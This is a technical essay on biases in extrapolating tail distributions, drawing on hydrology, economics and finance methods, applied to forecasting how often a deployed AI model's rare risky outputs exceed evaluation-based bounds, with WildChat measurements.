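Hydrologists have argued about plotting positions for about a century because the choice affects how high they think a dam or flood wall should be. They rank each year's highest flood, assign each a return period (the average number of years between floods at least that large), and draw a line through the points. The University of Plymouth's *Probability plotting positions/estimators Lecture* lists Hazen's 1914 formula, (i − 0.5)/m, Weibull's 1939 formula, i/(m + 1), and Gringorten's. For the largest flood in a 50-year record, Weibull's formula gives a return period of 51 years, Gringorten's about 90 and Hazen's 100.

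Cunnane (1978), in *Unbiased plotting positions*, argued that the formula should be chosen so that flood sizes read from the finished plot are right on average and have as little squared error as possible. The common view had been that the choice was arbitrary. By Cunnane's standard, each observation belongs at its mean position on the plot's scale, which depends on the type of distribution. Weibull's formula is right only for a uniform distribution. Cunnane recommended the 0.44 in Gringorten's formula for exponential and Gumbel distributions, and suggested 0.4 as a compromise for anyone who wanted a single formula for every distribution.

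Makkonen took the opposite view in *Plotting positions in extreme value analysis* (2006), arguing that Weibull's formula, i/(m + 1), is the only correct plotting position for estimating return periods. The other formulas make extreme weather look rarer, so he called for a review of building codes based on them. Two years later, in *Bringing closure to the plotting position controversy*, he said that engineers should abandon all the alternatives. Cook defended the older methods, and *Reply to Comments on "Plotting positions in extreme value analysis"* (2011) answered that Weibull's formula gives an exact probability with no sampling error.

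If 50 past floods and next year's are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the 51 is equally likely to be the largest, so next year's flood has exactly a 1/51 chance of breaking the record. Likewise, if the next prompt and the m evaluation prompts are independent and come from the same distribution, the next prompt has a 1/(m + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them.

But this probability is an average over all the records that might have occurred, whereas the tail-line forecast needs positions that put a straight line in the right place on a logarithmic scale. Cunnane's argument holds for that purpose. Mackay and Jonathan show how much the choice of average matters. For the largest of m observations, the average exceedance probability corresponds to a return period of m + 1, while the median return period is about 1.44m and the mean return period is infinite. They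 recommend the median because the median probability converts directly into the median return period or score.

In *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026) say that Weibull's and Hazen's formulas are both common choices and that the best one depends on the type of plot.

For the tail-line forecast, switching to Gringorten's formula removes nearly all of the level and spacing effects. That leaves the inversion effect, which raises the forecast, and the read-off effect, which lowers it. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average error for 49 combinations of k between 5 and 50 and R between 2 and 1,000. It ranged from −0.42 to +0.20 slope units, compared with −0.07 to +3.11 for Weibull's formula, and was negative in 41 of the 49 combinations. The switch therefore replaces a large bias in the safer direction with a small one that is usually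 in the dangerous direction. Applying Gringorten's formula to the highest deployment score as well, and reading the line at that depth, makes the average error positive in all 49 combinations, between +0.18 and +0.83.

### Rank minus one half

Economists found the same bias while studying the sizes of cities, firms and fortunes, which often have Pareto tails. In such a tail, the fraction of cities larger than s falls as s^(−ζ), where ζ is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. To estimate ζ, economists often regress the logarithm of each city's rank on the logarithm of its size. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity has an exponential tail, so the tail-line forecast uses the same regression in different units.

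Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009) proved in *Rank-1/2* that the usual regression on k observations makes the exponent too small on average, by a fraction of about (log k)²/(4k). For k = 50, that is 7.7%. In their simulations with a true exponent of 1 and 50 observations, the average estimate was 0.924, almost exactly as the formula predicts. An exponent that is too small makes the tail look too heavy, so a forecast based on it is too high.

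They corrected this by replacing each rank i with i − 1/2 before taking the logarithm, which raised the average estimate to 1.011. They also proved that no other constant shift removes the leading part of the bias. Subtracting 1/2 works because log(i − 1/2) follows the harmonic numbers, and therefore the mean depths, more closely than log i does. Hazen's formula, which is more than 90 years older, also subtracts 1/2 from the rank.

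However, the correction would not fully fix the tail-line forecast, because the forecast uses the reciprocal of the exponent. When estimates scatter around the right exponent, their reciprocals are too large on average. For instance, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 average 1, but their reciprocals, 1.25 and 0.83, average 1.04. Estimates scatter much more with ten scores than with 50, which makes the remaining error much larger too.

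### Removing the bias exactly

Schwarzer and Niekum describe two ways to make the average rank error exactly zero. One is to regress score on depth instead of depth on score. The forecaster places each evaluation score at its true mean depth, fits a line by least squares, and reads it at H_n, the mean depth of the highest deployment score. On a straight tail, the average scores lie exactly on the true line. The forecast is a weighted sum of the scores, so its average lies on the true line too. This works for every k and n, and for exponential scores the result goes back to Lloyd in 1952.

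The other way keeps the regression of Jones and colleagues. Using mean depths alone leaves the inversion effect, which causes an average error of +0.43 in the password experiment. To cancel it, the forecaster can spread the mean depths farther from their average, by 8.7% for k = 10, or keep Weibull's positions and read the line at a shallower depth. For a forecast from 1,000 inputs to 100,000, the right depth is that of a one-in-31,000 input. If a ten-point fit produced the line in the worked example, this correction would lower the forecast for the best of 100,000 prompts from about one success in 60 tries to about one in 150.

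Both versions need a constant that changes with k. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no single set of positions and reading depths removes the bias of this regression at every k for two different deployment sizes. The requirements for k = 2 and k = 3 already conflict. A developer who always fits ten scores can calculate the constant once, but one who varies k would do better to regress score on depth.

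### Scatter that remains after correction

In the password experiment, squared bias accounts for only 1.0 of the mean squared rank error of 10.4. The rest is scatter between evaluation sets and between deployments. The root-mean-square error is about 3.2 units. With the slope in the worked example, an error of that size could turn a forecast of 1.7% into 0.07% or 9.8%.

| Forecast from the ten highest scores | Average error | Mean squared error |
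|---|---|---|
| Tail line with positions i/(m + 1) | +1.00 | 10.4 |
| Tail line with mean depths, read at H_n | +0.43 | 8.1 |
| Tail line with positions i/(m + 1), read at the corrected depth | 0 | 7.3 |
| Tail line with mean depths spread apart, read at H_n | 0 | 7.1 |
| Score regressed on mean depth, read at H_n | 0 | 6.9 |
| Best unbiased forecast | 0 | 5.5 |
| Lowest possible squared error | −0.58 | 5.1 |

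The corrections lower the squared error by more than the 1.0 due to bias. They either flatten the line or extend it less far, which also reduces the forecast error caused by a mistake in the slope.

The best unbiased forecast estimates the slope as the average amount by which the nine highest evaluation scores exceed the tenth, instead of fitting a regression. This estimate is unbiased when the tail is straight. The forecast then extends a line with that slope from the tenth score across 5.8 units of depth, the average difference in depth between that score and the highest deployment score.

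Multiplying this extension by 0.9 gives the lowest squared error, 5.1, of any forecast that shifts and rescales with the ten scores, but it makes the forecast 0.58 units too low on average. A developer who minimises squared error alone would therefore accept a bias in the dangerous direction to get slightly less scatter.

About 1.6 of the remaining 5.1 comes from chance variation in the highest deployment score, which no forecast made from an evaluation set can remove. Fitting the line to more scores would reduce much of the rest if the tail really were straight, but the added scores would come from less extreme inputs, which a straight line may describe less well. Retraining the model can shrink the error in the score by making the tail less steep, but it cannot change the distribution of the error in slope units.

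The gap between the regressions and the best unbiased forecast reflects a known weakness of least squares. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend estimating a power law's exponent by maximum likelihood, which uses the average amount by which the logarithms exceed a threshold, much as the best unbiased forecast does. In large samples, the usual regression estimate has twice the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate. Part of the extra variance comes from estimating the line's intercept along with its slope. According to *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024), fixing the intercept in advance reduces the variance from 2 to 1.25 times that of maximum likelihood.

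The best-known examples in the criticism by Clauset and colleagues come from fitting lines to histograms, which the tail-line forecast does not do. They generated 10,000 values from a power law whose density has an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to a histogram of the values on logarithmic axes gave estimates of 1.39 and 1.19, depending on the width of the bars. Fitting a line to the ranked values, as the tail-line forecast does, gave 2.487. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) likewise found histogram fits far more biased than fits to cumulative counts. The bias of a rank-based fit is negligible with 10,000 points, but with ten it makes the line 32% too steep, as described above.

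Gabaix and Ibragimov's warning about error bars also applies in full. Regression software calculates the standard error of a slope as if each point had its own independent noise, but ranked scores share noise, so if the tenth-highest score is unusually high, the nine above it probably are too. In their simulations with 50 observations, the software reported a standard error of 0.024, while the estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.185. A developer who relied on the reported figure would understate the uncertainty in a forecast's slope nearly eightfold.

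Ten points that lie along a line are also weak evidence that the tail stays straight as far out as deployment reaches. Ranked scores always rise in order, so they tend to lie near some line, usually with a high r², whatever distribution they come from. Clauset and colleagues point out that small samples from distributions nothing like a power law can appear to follow one, and that a log-normal distribution can stay close to a power law over many orders of magnitude.

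## How the shape of the tail pushes the forecast up or down

A tail that bends away from the fitted line adds a curvature error to the forecast, and this error can have either sign. The sign depends on the hazard rate, a term that actuaries use for the death rate among people who have reached a given age. For risk scores, it is the rate at which inputs drop out as the score rises, among the inputs that have got that far:

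h(s) = f(s)/S(s),

where f is the probability density of the scores and S is the survival function. Because depth is −log S, h is also the depth gained per unit of score. Conversely, the score rises by 1/h per unit of depth, which is the slope of the tail.

An exponential tail has a constant hazard rate, so its slope never changes. If the hazard rate rises with the score, the tail is lighter than exponential. Scores then level off as inputs get rarer, and a line fitted to the evaluation set overestimates them. If the hazard rate falls as the score rises, the tail is heavier than exponential, so scores climb faster and faster and the line eventually underestimates them.

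The table shows how large the effect is when there is no rank error. A straight line runs through the exact scores of the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 inputs and continues to the one-in-100,000 input.

| Scores | Hazard rate in the tail | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000, by the line | One in 100,000, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Normal | rises | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
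| Even between 0 and 1 | rises | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 |
| Log-normal | falls | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 71.2 |
| Pareto (S = 1/s²) | falls | 10 | 31.6 | 74.9 | 316 |

The line is meant to forecast the score that one input in 100,000 exceeds. For normal scores, it gives a value that only about one input in 500,000 exceeds, so the forecast is too high. For evenly spread scores, it gives a value above the maximum. For Pareto scores, it gives a value that one input in 5,600 exceeds, so the forecast is far too low.

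Schwarzer and Niekum derive the same rule for a fit to k scores. To a first approximation, their curvature error is proportional to how fast the tail's slope is changing at depth log m, and it grows roughly with the square of log R. The average rank error grows only in proportion to log R, so curvature matters more the further the line extends. Enlarging the evaluation set slowly reduces the bend per unit of slope for normal and log-normal scores, but doesn't change it for Pareto and bounded scores.

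### Scores that approach a ceiling

Some scores follow a nearly straight line through the evaluation set and then stop rising. Suppose a behaviour consists of one fixed sentence, but the model has ten equally natural ways to word it. Even a prompt that always elicits one of the ten wordings would give that exact sentence an elicitation probability of only about 0.1. In the earlier worked example, the tail line passes 0.1 at about one input in 2.6 million and reaches 0.45 at one in a billion. The forecast at one in a billion would then be more than four times too high, and an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would not reveal the error.

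In such a case, the hazard rate is steady over the depths that the evaluation covers and rises sharply just below the ceiling. A formula based on the bend at depth log m cannot capture this rise, so Schwarzer and Niekum count its effect in the remainder of their decomposition. The effect is the opposite of the missing-kind error, in which scores jump upwards somewhere beyond the evaluation set.

### Five scores from real conversations

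Schwarzer and Niekum measured how large these errors are on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real users and a chatbot. They took the first English message of each conversation, which gave 602,365 prompts, and computed five scores on all or part of this set:

- the length of the chatbot's reply;
- a toxicity rating from the classifier Detoxify;
- the probability that the small open model Qwen3-0.6B would begin its reply with an offensive word, for the 121,097 prompts from conversations flagged as harmful or toxic;
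- how improbable Qwen3-0.6B found the chatbot's reply, averaged over its tokens (words or word fragments);
- the same improbability, summed over the reply.

Only some of these scores measure risk, but all have natural tails. For each score, the researchers repeatedly drew an evaluation set of m = 5,000 and a deployment set of n = 50,000, fitted a line to the ten highest evaluation scores, and compared its forecast with the highest deployment score. They also tried two other evaluation sizes with the same ratio of deployment to evaluation size, R = 10. On a straight tail, the average error at this ratio would be +0.79 slope units.

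| Score | Average error, m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rating | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Reply length | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Improbability per token | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Total improbability | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Forecasts of the same score can be too low or too high. For the same model and collection of prompts, the forecast for offensive first words was 2.5 units too low with 1,000 prompts and 3.4 units too high with 25,000.

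Measuring the curvature at the edge of the evaluation set would not have helped much either. For reply length at m = 5,000, the average error predicted from the rank error and the local curvature together was −0.5, but the actual average was +1.85. The predicted errors were −3.0 for offensive first words and −5.3 for the toxicity rating, but both forecasts were too high on average. The prediction was close only for improbability per token, at +0.53 compared with a measured +0.83.

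A ceiling on the scores would explain the three large discrepancies. On all three scores, the hazard rate rises near the top, farther into the tail than a sample of 5,000 prompts reaches. When Schwarzer and Niekum ran the same calculation on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the remainder was +5.65 units, compared with +2.36 to +7.80 for the three scores. Exponential and log-normal samples left almost no remainder, and a Pareto sample left about −0.7.

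They are cautious about this explanation because their estimate of the local bend depends on how wide a stretch of the tail they use. With a narrow stretch, reply length had a curvature error of −4.71 and a remainder of +5.75. With a stretch four times as wide, the figures were +2.48 and −1.55. The total barely changed, so the data determine the total error well but not how it divides into curvature and remainder. Drawing the prompts without replacement changed the averages by up to 0.89 units. As m grew, none of the three scores' errors moved steadily towards the straight-tail value of +0.79. This is consistent with a ceiling, but the errors swung too much to confirm one.

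### The Hill estimator and where its bias comes from

Statisticians in finance and insurance have worked on the same problem for half a century, mostly for losses whose tails are close to a power law. Their standard tool is the Hill estimator of 1975, which measures how heavy such a tail is. If X_i is the i-th highest value in the sample, the estimate from the top k values is

H = (1/k) × Σ (log X_i − log X_(k+1)), summed over i = 1 to k.

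The Hill estimator is the average amount by which the logarithms of the top k values exceed the logarithm of the next largest value. It estimates the shape parameter ξ when ξ is positive and the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−1/ξ). On a logarithmic scale, ξ is the slope of the tail, so the Hill estimator also estimates the slope of a tail line. For elicitation probabilities p, applying it to 1/(−log p) gives the slope of the risk score −log(−log p).

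On an exact power law the Hill estimator is unbiased for every k. Real tails are power laws only approximately, and a common way to describe the departure is

S(x) = C × x^(−1/ξ) × (1 + D × x^(ρ/ξ)),

where ρ is negative, so that the second-order term, the one with D, fades as x grows. The bias follows in four steps.

1. Set S(x) = 1/t, so that x is the value that one observation in t exceeds, and take logarithms. To a close approximation, log x = ξ log t + ξ log C + ξD × x^(ρ/ξ).
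2. In the small last term, replace x by its main part, (Ct)^ξ. The term becomes ξD × (Ct)^ρ.
3. Differentiate with respect to log t, which is depth. The slope at rarity t is ξ + A(t), where A(t) = ξρD × (Ct)^ρ.
4. Average this slope over the depths beyond the threshold, which lies at rarity m/k. A share e^(−v) of the top k values lies at least v units of depth further out, where A has shrunk by a factor of e^(ρv). The average of A is therefore A(m/k) × ∫ e^(ρv) e^(−v) dv, taken from 0 to infinity, which equals A(m/k)/(1 − ρ).

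The last expression is the bias, which has the opposite sign to D because ρ is negative. *Direct Reduction of Bias of the Classical Hill Estimator* (Caeiro, Gomes and Pestana, 2005) starts from the same formula.

Student's t distribution, a common model for financial returns, has a negative D. Its density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. For large x, this is a power of x multiplied by roughly 1 − ν(ν + 1)/(2x²), and integrating the density leaves a negative second-order term. The Hill estimator therefore overestimates how heavy the tail is, and forecasts based on it are too high.

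A mixture of two kinds of losses can produce the opposite bias. Suppose 99% of losses have survival function x^(−4) and 1% have x^(−2). The combined survival function is S(x) = 0.01 × x^(−2) × (1 + 99x^(−2)), so the heavier kind dominates at large x and D is positive. The Hill estimator then underestimates how heavy the tail is, and forecasts of extreme losses are too low.

### How many of the highest values to use

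The bias depends on k through A(m/k). Raising k moves the threshold toward the middle of the distribution, where the power law fits less well. Lowering k leaves fewer values to average, which raises the standard error, since it is about ξ/√k. A sample of 1,000 from Student's t with two degrees of freedom, whose true ξ is 0.5, gives roughly these results.

| Top values used | Average Hill estimate | Approximate standard error |
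|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The estimate from 250 values looks the most precise but is the worst of the three. A seemingly modest error in the slope can also grow when the forecast extends far. Projecting from the top tenth to the one-in-a-million value with the average slope of 0.59 gives a value 2.3 times too high. Projecting from the top hundredth with a slope of 0.51 gives a value only 6% too high on average, but individual forecasts vary much more.

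No rule for choosing k is generally accepted. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40. It rejects always using a fixed share of the data, because the share should shrink as the sample grows. It also suggests a minimum of about 20 values for fits that estimate the shape. The tail-line forecast fixes the shape and uses half as many.

One example is summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, with 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. Hill-based forecasts of the 100-year rainfall kept rising as the fit included more of the highest totals. The generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible model, gave nearly constant forecasts even though its shape estimate varied, and for extrapolation the stability of the forecast matters more than that of the parameter.

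### Letting the tail bend

The generalised Pareto distribution is part of a method that engineers and insurers call peaks over threshold. The forecaster picks a high threshold u, keeps only the amounts by which observations exceed it, and fits

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. Extreme value theory supports this choice, because for a very wide class of distributions the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. McNeil used it on large fire losses because reinsurers, who insure other insurers, have to price cover for the part of a loss above some very high amount.

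The reciprocal of this distribution's hazard rate is σ + ξx, a straight line in x. The shape ξ thus measures how fast the slope of the tail changes as the score rises. At v units of depth beyond the threshold, the score is

u + σ × (e^(ξv) − 1)/ξ,

which becomes the straight line u + σv when ξ = 0. Fitting ξ therefore allows for tails that bend steadily in either direction.

However, small differences in ξ can change the forecast greatly when it extrapolates as far as AI forecasts must. In the worked example, with the threshold at the one-in-100 input and the same slope there, the forecast elicitation probability for the one-in-a-billion input is 45% if ξ = 0, 3% if ξ = −0.1, and 99% if ξ = 0.1. Ten scores cannot distinguish between these shapes, and even with a thousand scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.03.

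Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, is also biased in small samples, even when the generalised Pareto distribution is exactly right. In *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, Giles, Feng and Godwin (2011) simulated 50,000 samples for each of several shapes and sample sizes. The estimate of ξ was too low on average in every case. With 50 excesses, it was 12% too low for a true ξ of 0.4, 26% for 0.2 and 57% for 0.1, which are all absolute errors close to 0.05. The scale estimate was about 6% too high, which offsets part of the error near the threshold but less of it further out, so far extrapolations will tend to be too low.

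Their correction uses a formula to approximate the bias from the fitted values of ξ and σ, then subtracts it. For a true ξ of 0.2 and 50 excesses, this changed the average error from −26% to +3% and reduced the mean squared error by 28%. They also applied it to the Dow Jones index from July 2008 to July 2009, using the 66 days on which the index fell by more than 2%. The correction raised the fitted ξ from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss exceeded on the worst 1% of days rose only from 6.9% to 7.1%, while the average loss on those days rose from 8.8% to 9.5%.

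The correction is less reliable for tails with a ceiling, which have a negative ξ. The formula breaks down as the estimate approaches −1/3, so Giles and colleagues applied it only to estimates above −0.2. If the true ξ is around −0.1 or −0.2, many of the estimates above that cutoff are already too high, and the correction raises them further. With a true ξ of −0.1 and 50 excesses, the correction reduced the average error but increased the mean squared error by 8%. A score spread evenly between 0 and 1 has ξ = −1, far outside the range where the method works.

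Correcting the parameters does not automatically correct the forecast, because the forecast depends on the shape parameter ξ through an exponential. For the generalised Pareto and related fits, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reported that no small-sample bias formulas were available for the risk measures themselves.

### Subtracting the bias of the Hill estimator

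A separate line of work tries to remove the bias that comes from an inexact power law. Caeiro and colleagues write A(t) as ξβt^ρ and multiply the Hill estimate by

1 − β(m/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ),

which cancels the main part of the bias. The difficulty is that β and ρ are unknown too. Estimating β from the same top k values multiplies the variance of the corrected estimate by ((1 − ρ)/ρ)², which is 4 for ρ = −1 and 9 for ρ = −0.5. If ρ also comes from those values, the factor becomes 16 or 81.

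To avoid this, they estimate β and ρ from many more values, which in large samples gives the corrected estimate the same variance as the uncorrected one. But their rule for how many values to use gives 999 for a sample of 1,000. In an AI evaluation, the correction to the tail would thus depend on inputs that the model handles safely, which the tail-line forecast deliberately leaves out.

The correction gives useful but uneven gains in simulations. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the Hill estimator divided by that of the corrected estimator above, so a ratio over 1 means the correction helped.

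| Distribution | Sample size | Both at the best k for Hill | Each at its own best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burr, ρ = −1 | 1,000 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Student's t, ν = 2 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.97 |
| Student's t, ν = 1 | 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| Student's t, ν = 1 | 200 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

The Burr distribution is another heavy-tailed family. The larger gains in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because Caeiro and colleagues had no way to find the best k for the corrected estimator without knowing the true distribution. In the smallest sample from Student's t with one degree of freedom, the correction made the estimate worse at the k that suits the Hill estimator. All the distributions in these simulations have a negative D, so we can learn little from them about tails that look too light, which is the dangerous case.

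Similar corrections exist for peaks over threshold. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) describes one for estimating the average loss beyond a chosen quantile, which also needs estimates of ρ and A. All these corrections assume that the second-order formula holds, but *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) acknowledges that real data may not follow it. Belzile and Davison find second-order terms so hard to estimate that using them in data analysis seems impossible.

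A further objection to using these corrections for AI forecasts is that they all infer the bend beyond the sample from the bend inside it. In the WildChat measurements, the bend inside the sample gave the wrong direction for three of the four scores with a published breakdown.

### Checks for an AI evaluation

A developer can still check how much a forecast depends on the assumption of a straight tail, most easily by repeating the forecast with different values of k. Even on a straight tail, the average forecast at R = 10 falls by about 0.8 slope units as k rises from 10 to 79, because the rank error shrinks to zero. A forecast that rises with k, or falls by much more than this, suggests that the tail bends.

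Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on two of the WildChat scores. For reply length, the average error stayed close to the straight-tail prediction, crossing zero near k = 80 and reaching −1.5 slope units at k = 500. For improbability per token, the average error rose from +1.1 at k = 10 to +6.7 at k = 500, which they attribute to curvature. They expect the error on a curved tail to usually be smallest at an intermediate k, because adding scores first reduces noise and then introduces error from the curvature.

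The hazard rate can be estimated from the gaps between neighbouring scores. On a straight tail, the gap between the i-th highest score and the one below it, multiplied by i, has the same average for every i. If these scaled gaps shrink towards the top, the hazard rate is rising and the line will probably over-predict. If they widen, the line will probably under-predict. Each scaled gap has a standard deviation about as large as its average, so ten of them can reveal only a drastic bend. A plot of several hundred scores shows the shape more clearly, but most of those scores lie well below the extreme tail.

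A developer could also show how much the forecast depends on the choice of tail family by fitting the straight line, a generalised Pareto distribution and perhaps a normal distribution to the same scores, and publishing all the forecasts at deployment size. In the worked example, tail shapes that could never be distinguished using ten scores gave forecasts of 3%, 45% and 99%. Reporting only the middle figure would hide most of the developer's uncertainty.

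None of these checks can detect a ceiling that lies beyond the evaluation set. Sometimes the ceiling is clear from how the score is built. For example, a reply has a maximum length, a classifier has a highest rating it ever gives, and a fixed sentence shares probability with other wordings. Looking for such limits before fitting anything takes little effort, and an evaluation set of any practical size may not show them.

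## Why an unbiased estimate of a tail can still be exceeded too often

Even when the tail is exactly straight and a forecast has no average error, outcomes can exceed the forecast bound several times more often than they should. Banks and insurers have studied this problem because they must hold enough money to cover all but the rarest losses, but have little data on them.

They usually express the requirement as a Value-at-Risk, the level that losses exceed with a stated small probability over a fixed period. European insurance rules, for example, limit an insurer's chance of insolvency to 0.5% a year. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, point out that choosing the height of a flood wall or the size of a stock of antiviral drugs poses the same problem. An AI evaluation poses it too, because Q(n) is the Value-at-Risk of one input's risk score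 at probability 1/n.

### A one-in-1,000 bound from ten excesses

Suppose losses exceed a threshold by exponentially distributed amounts with an unknown mean, θ. A forecaster has seen k = 10 of these excesses and wants a bound that only one future excess in 1,000 will pass.

1. An excess is larger than x with probability exp(−x/θ). If θ were known, the bound would be θ × log 1000, or about 6.9θ.
2. The forecaster uses the average of the ten excesses, θ̂, in place of θ. On average θ̂ equals θ, so the bound θ̂ × log 1000 is also right on average.
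3. For a given θ̂, the true chance that a future excess passes the bound is exp(−(θ̂/θ) × log 1000).
4. The ratio θ̂/θ is the average of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. For one such variable E, the average of exp(−tE) is 1/(1 + t). Setting t = log(1000)/k and multiplying the k factors gives an average exceedance rate of (1 + log(1000)/k)^(−k).

For k = 10, the rate is 1.69^(−10), or about 0.0052, which is five times the stated rate. For k = 100, it is about 0.0013.

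The rate is too high because underestimating θ raises it more than overestimating θ by the same amount lowers it. If θ̂ is 30% too high, the exceedance rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00013, but if θ̂ is 30% too low, the rate rises to 0.0079. The average of the two is four times the stated rate. About one sample in seven gives a bound that future excesses pass at ten or more times the stated rate, and those samples account for about 69% of all breaches.

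On a straight tail, the amounts by which risk scores exceed a threshold follow an exponential distribution, so the same calculation applies to AI evaluations. If one input in 100 scores above the threshold, and the bound is meant to be exceeded by one input in 100,000, then about one in 19,000 would exceed it, averaged over evaluations.

### Calculating the shortfall in advance

The formula does not contain θ, so a forecaster can calculate the excess breaches without knowing the true tail. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that this holds for every family of distributions that differ only in location and scale, and for any increasing transformation of such a family. These include the exponential, normal, log-normal and Weibull distributions, and the Pareto distribution with one unknown parameter. The table gives the average number of breaches per 1,000 for a bound that should be breached once.

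| Sample size | Exponential or Pareto | Normal or log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 32.4 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The normal and Weibull distributions do worse because they have two unknown parameters. The Weibull figures are for maximum likelihood, and an estimation method better suited to small samples reduces the 32.4 to 12.9.

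A heavier tail does not by itself make the bound more likely to be exceeded. The exponential and Pareto columns are identical because taking the exponential of the scores preserves their order, so the same outcomes exceed the bound. This is a practical advantage of exceedance rates over average errors. A forecast with zero average error in −log(−log p) generally has a nonzero average error in p, but its exceedance rate is the same on both scales.

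The rarer the event, the larger the relative error. With ten exponential excesses, a one-in-100 bound is exceeded 2.3 times as often as intended, and a one-in-1,000 bound 5.2 times as often. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million bound is exceeded about 170 times as often as intended.

Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two corrections. One is to aim for a rarer event than the one required. With ten exponential excesses, a forecaster who wants one breach in 1,000 should calculate the bound for one in about 21,000. The other is to replace the fitted distribution with a predictive distribution, which averages over all the values of θ that the data leave plausible. Starting from a prior density proportional to 1/θ, this gives

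P(excess > x) = (1 + x/(kθ̂))^(−k).

The average has a power-law tail even though every distribution in it is exponential, because the few large values of θ contribute most of the probability far out in the tail. Setting the exceedance probability to 1/1,000 with k = 10 gives a bound of 9.95θ̂, the same as under the other correction, instead of 6.91θ̂. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that the predictive distribution, with the corresponding prior, gives exactly the stated exceedance rate for all the families above. They recommend it for regulation because a regulator can then set one probability for all companies, whereas the other correction needs a different target for each.

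Companies can also pool their data. This makes each company's bound more reliable, but one unlucky sample makes all the bounds too low at once. In the paper's example with two companies, the chance that both fail is still no higher than without pooling.

Outside these families, an exact match may be impossible. Sweeting and Jewson (2026) report in *The predictive discrepancy* that the mismatch then shrinks in proportion to the sample size, but that the prior that removes most of it usually depends on the probability in question. They therefore look for priors that keep the mismatch small across all probabilities. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) apply the approach to extreme weather in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*.

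### Redefining "unbiased" for risk

Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, build the correction into the definition of bias. They call an estimate of the capital a bank needs unbiased if adding that capital makes the bank's position exactly acceptable, whatever the true parameters are. For Value-at-Risk with independent data, this means losses exceed the estimate at exactly the stated rate. Their definition generally differs from having zero average error, but the two agree when the risk measure is the average loss.

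Pitera and Schmidt derive an exact estimator for normally distributed losses. The usual estimate adds a multiple of the sample standard deviation to the sample mean, and takes that multiple from the normal distribution. For k observations, Pitera and Schmidt instead take the multiple from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and increase it by a factor of √((k + 1)/k). With ten observations and a bound meant to be exceeded one time in 1,000, the multiple rises from 3.09 to 4.51.

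The methods were tested on about 4,000 days of returns from the NASDAQ-100 stock index. Each block of 50 days was used to estimate a bound that losses should exceed 5% of the time, and breaches were counted in the next block. Losses exceeded the usual estimate, which assumes normally distributed returns, on 6.1% of days, and the corrected version on 5.5%. An estimate read directly from the ranked losses, with no assumed distribution, was exceeded on 6.9% of days. On simulated normal data, the rates were 5.6% for the usual estimate, 5.0% for the corrected one and 6.4% for the one based on ranked losses.

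The correction achieves the stated rate only when the data follow the assumed family of distributions. On 25 stock portfolios, it lowered the average breach rate only from 7.1% to 6.7%, so most of the excess had other causes, probably heavy tails and dependence between days. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) proposes a way to reduce the same kind of bias in other Value-at-Risk estimates.

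### Over-prediction that is still too low

Deployment inputs exceed the tail-line forecast too often for it to serve as a cautious bound, even though rank error makes it over-predict on average when the tail is straight.

On a straight tail, the tail-line forecast equals the tenth-highest evaluation score plus V times the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. V depends only on the relative spacing of the ten scores. For a fixed V, a new input scores above the forecast with probability

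10/(m + 1) × (1 + V/9)^(−9).

Setting this formula equal to 1/n and solving for V gives a calibrated bound, which inputs exceed at exactly the stated rate. For the tail line, V varies between evaluations. Because the formula is convex in V, the exceedance rate is at least the formula's value at the average V.

The table compares the tail line with the calibrated bound and with the best unbiased forecast of the highest deployment score. It gives the average height of each above Q(n), in units of the slope, and the breach rate of each as a multiple of 1/n.

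| Bound from the ten highest scores | Height, R = 100 | Breach rate, R = 100 | Height, R = 1,000,000 | Breach rate, R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unbiased forecast | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 | about 800 |
| Tail line | 2.1 | at least 2.0 | 5.0 | at least 190 |
| Calibrated bound | 3.5 | 1 | 29 | 1 |

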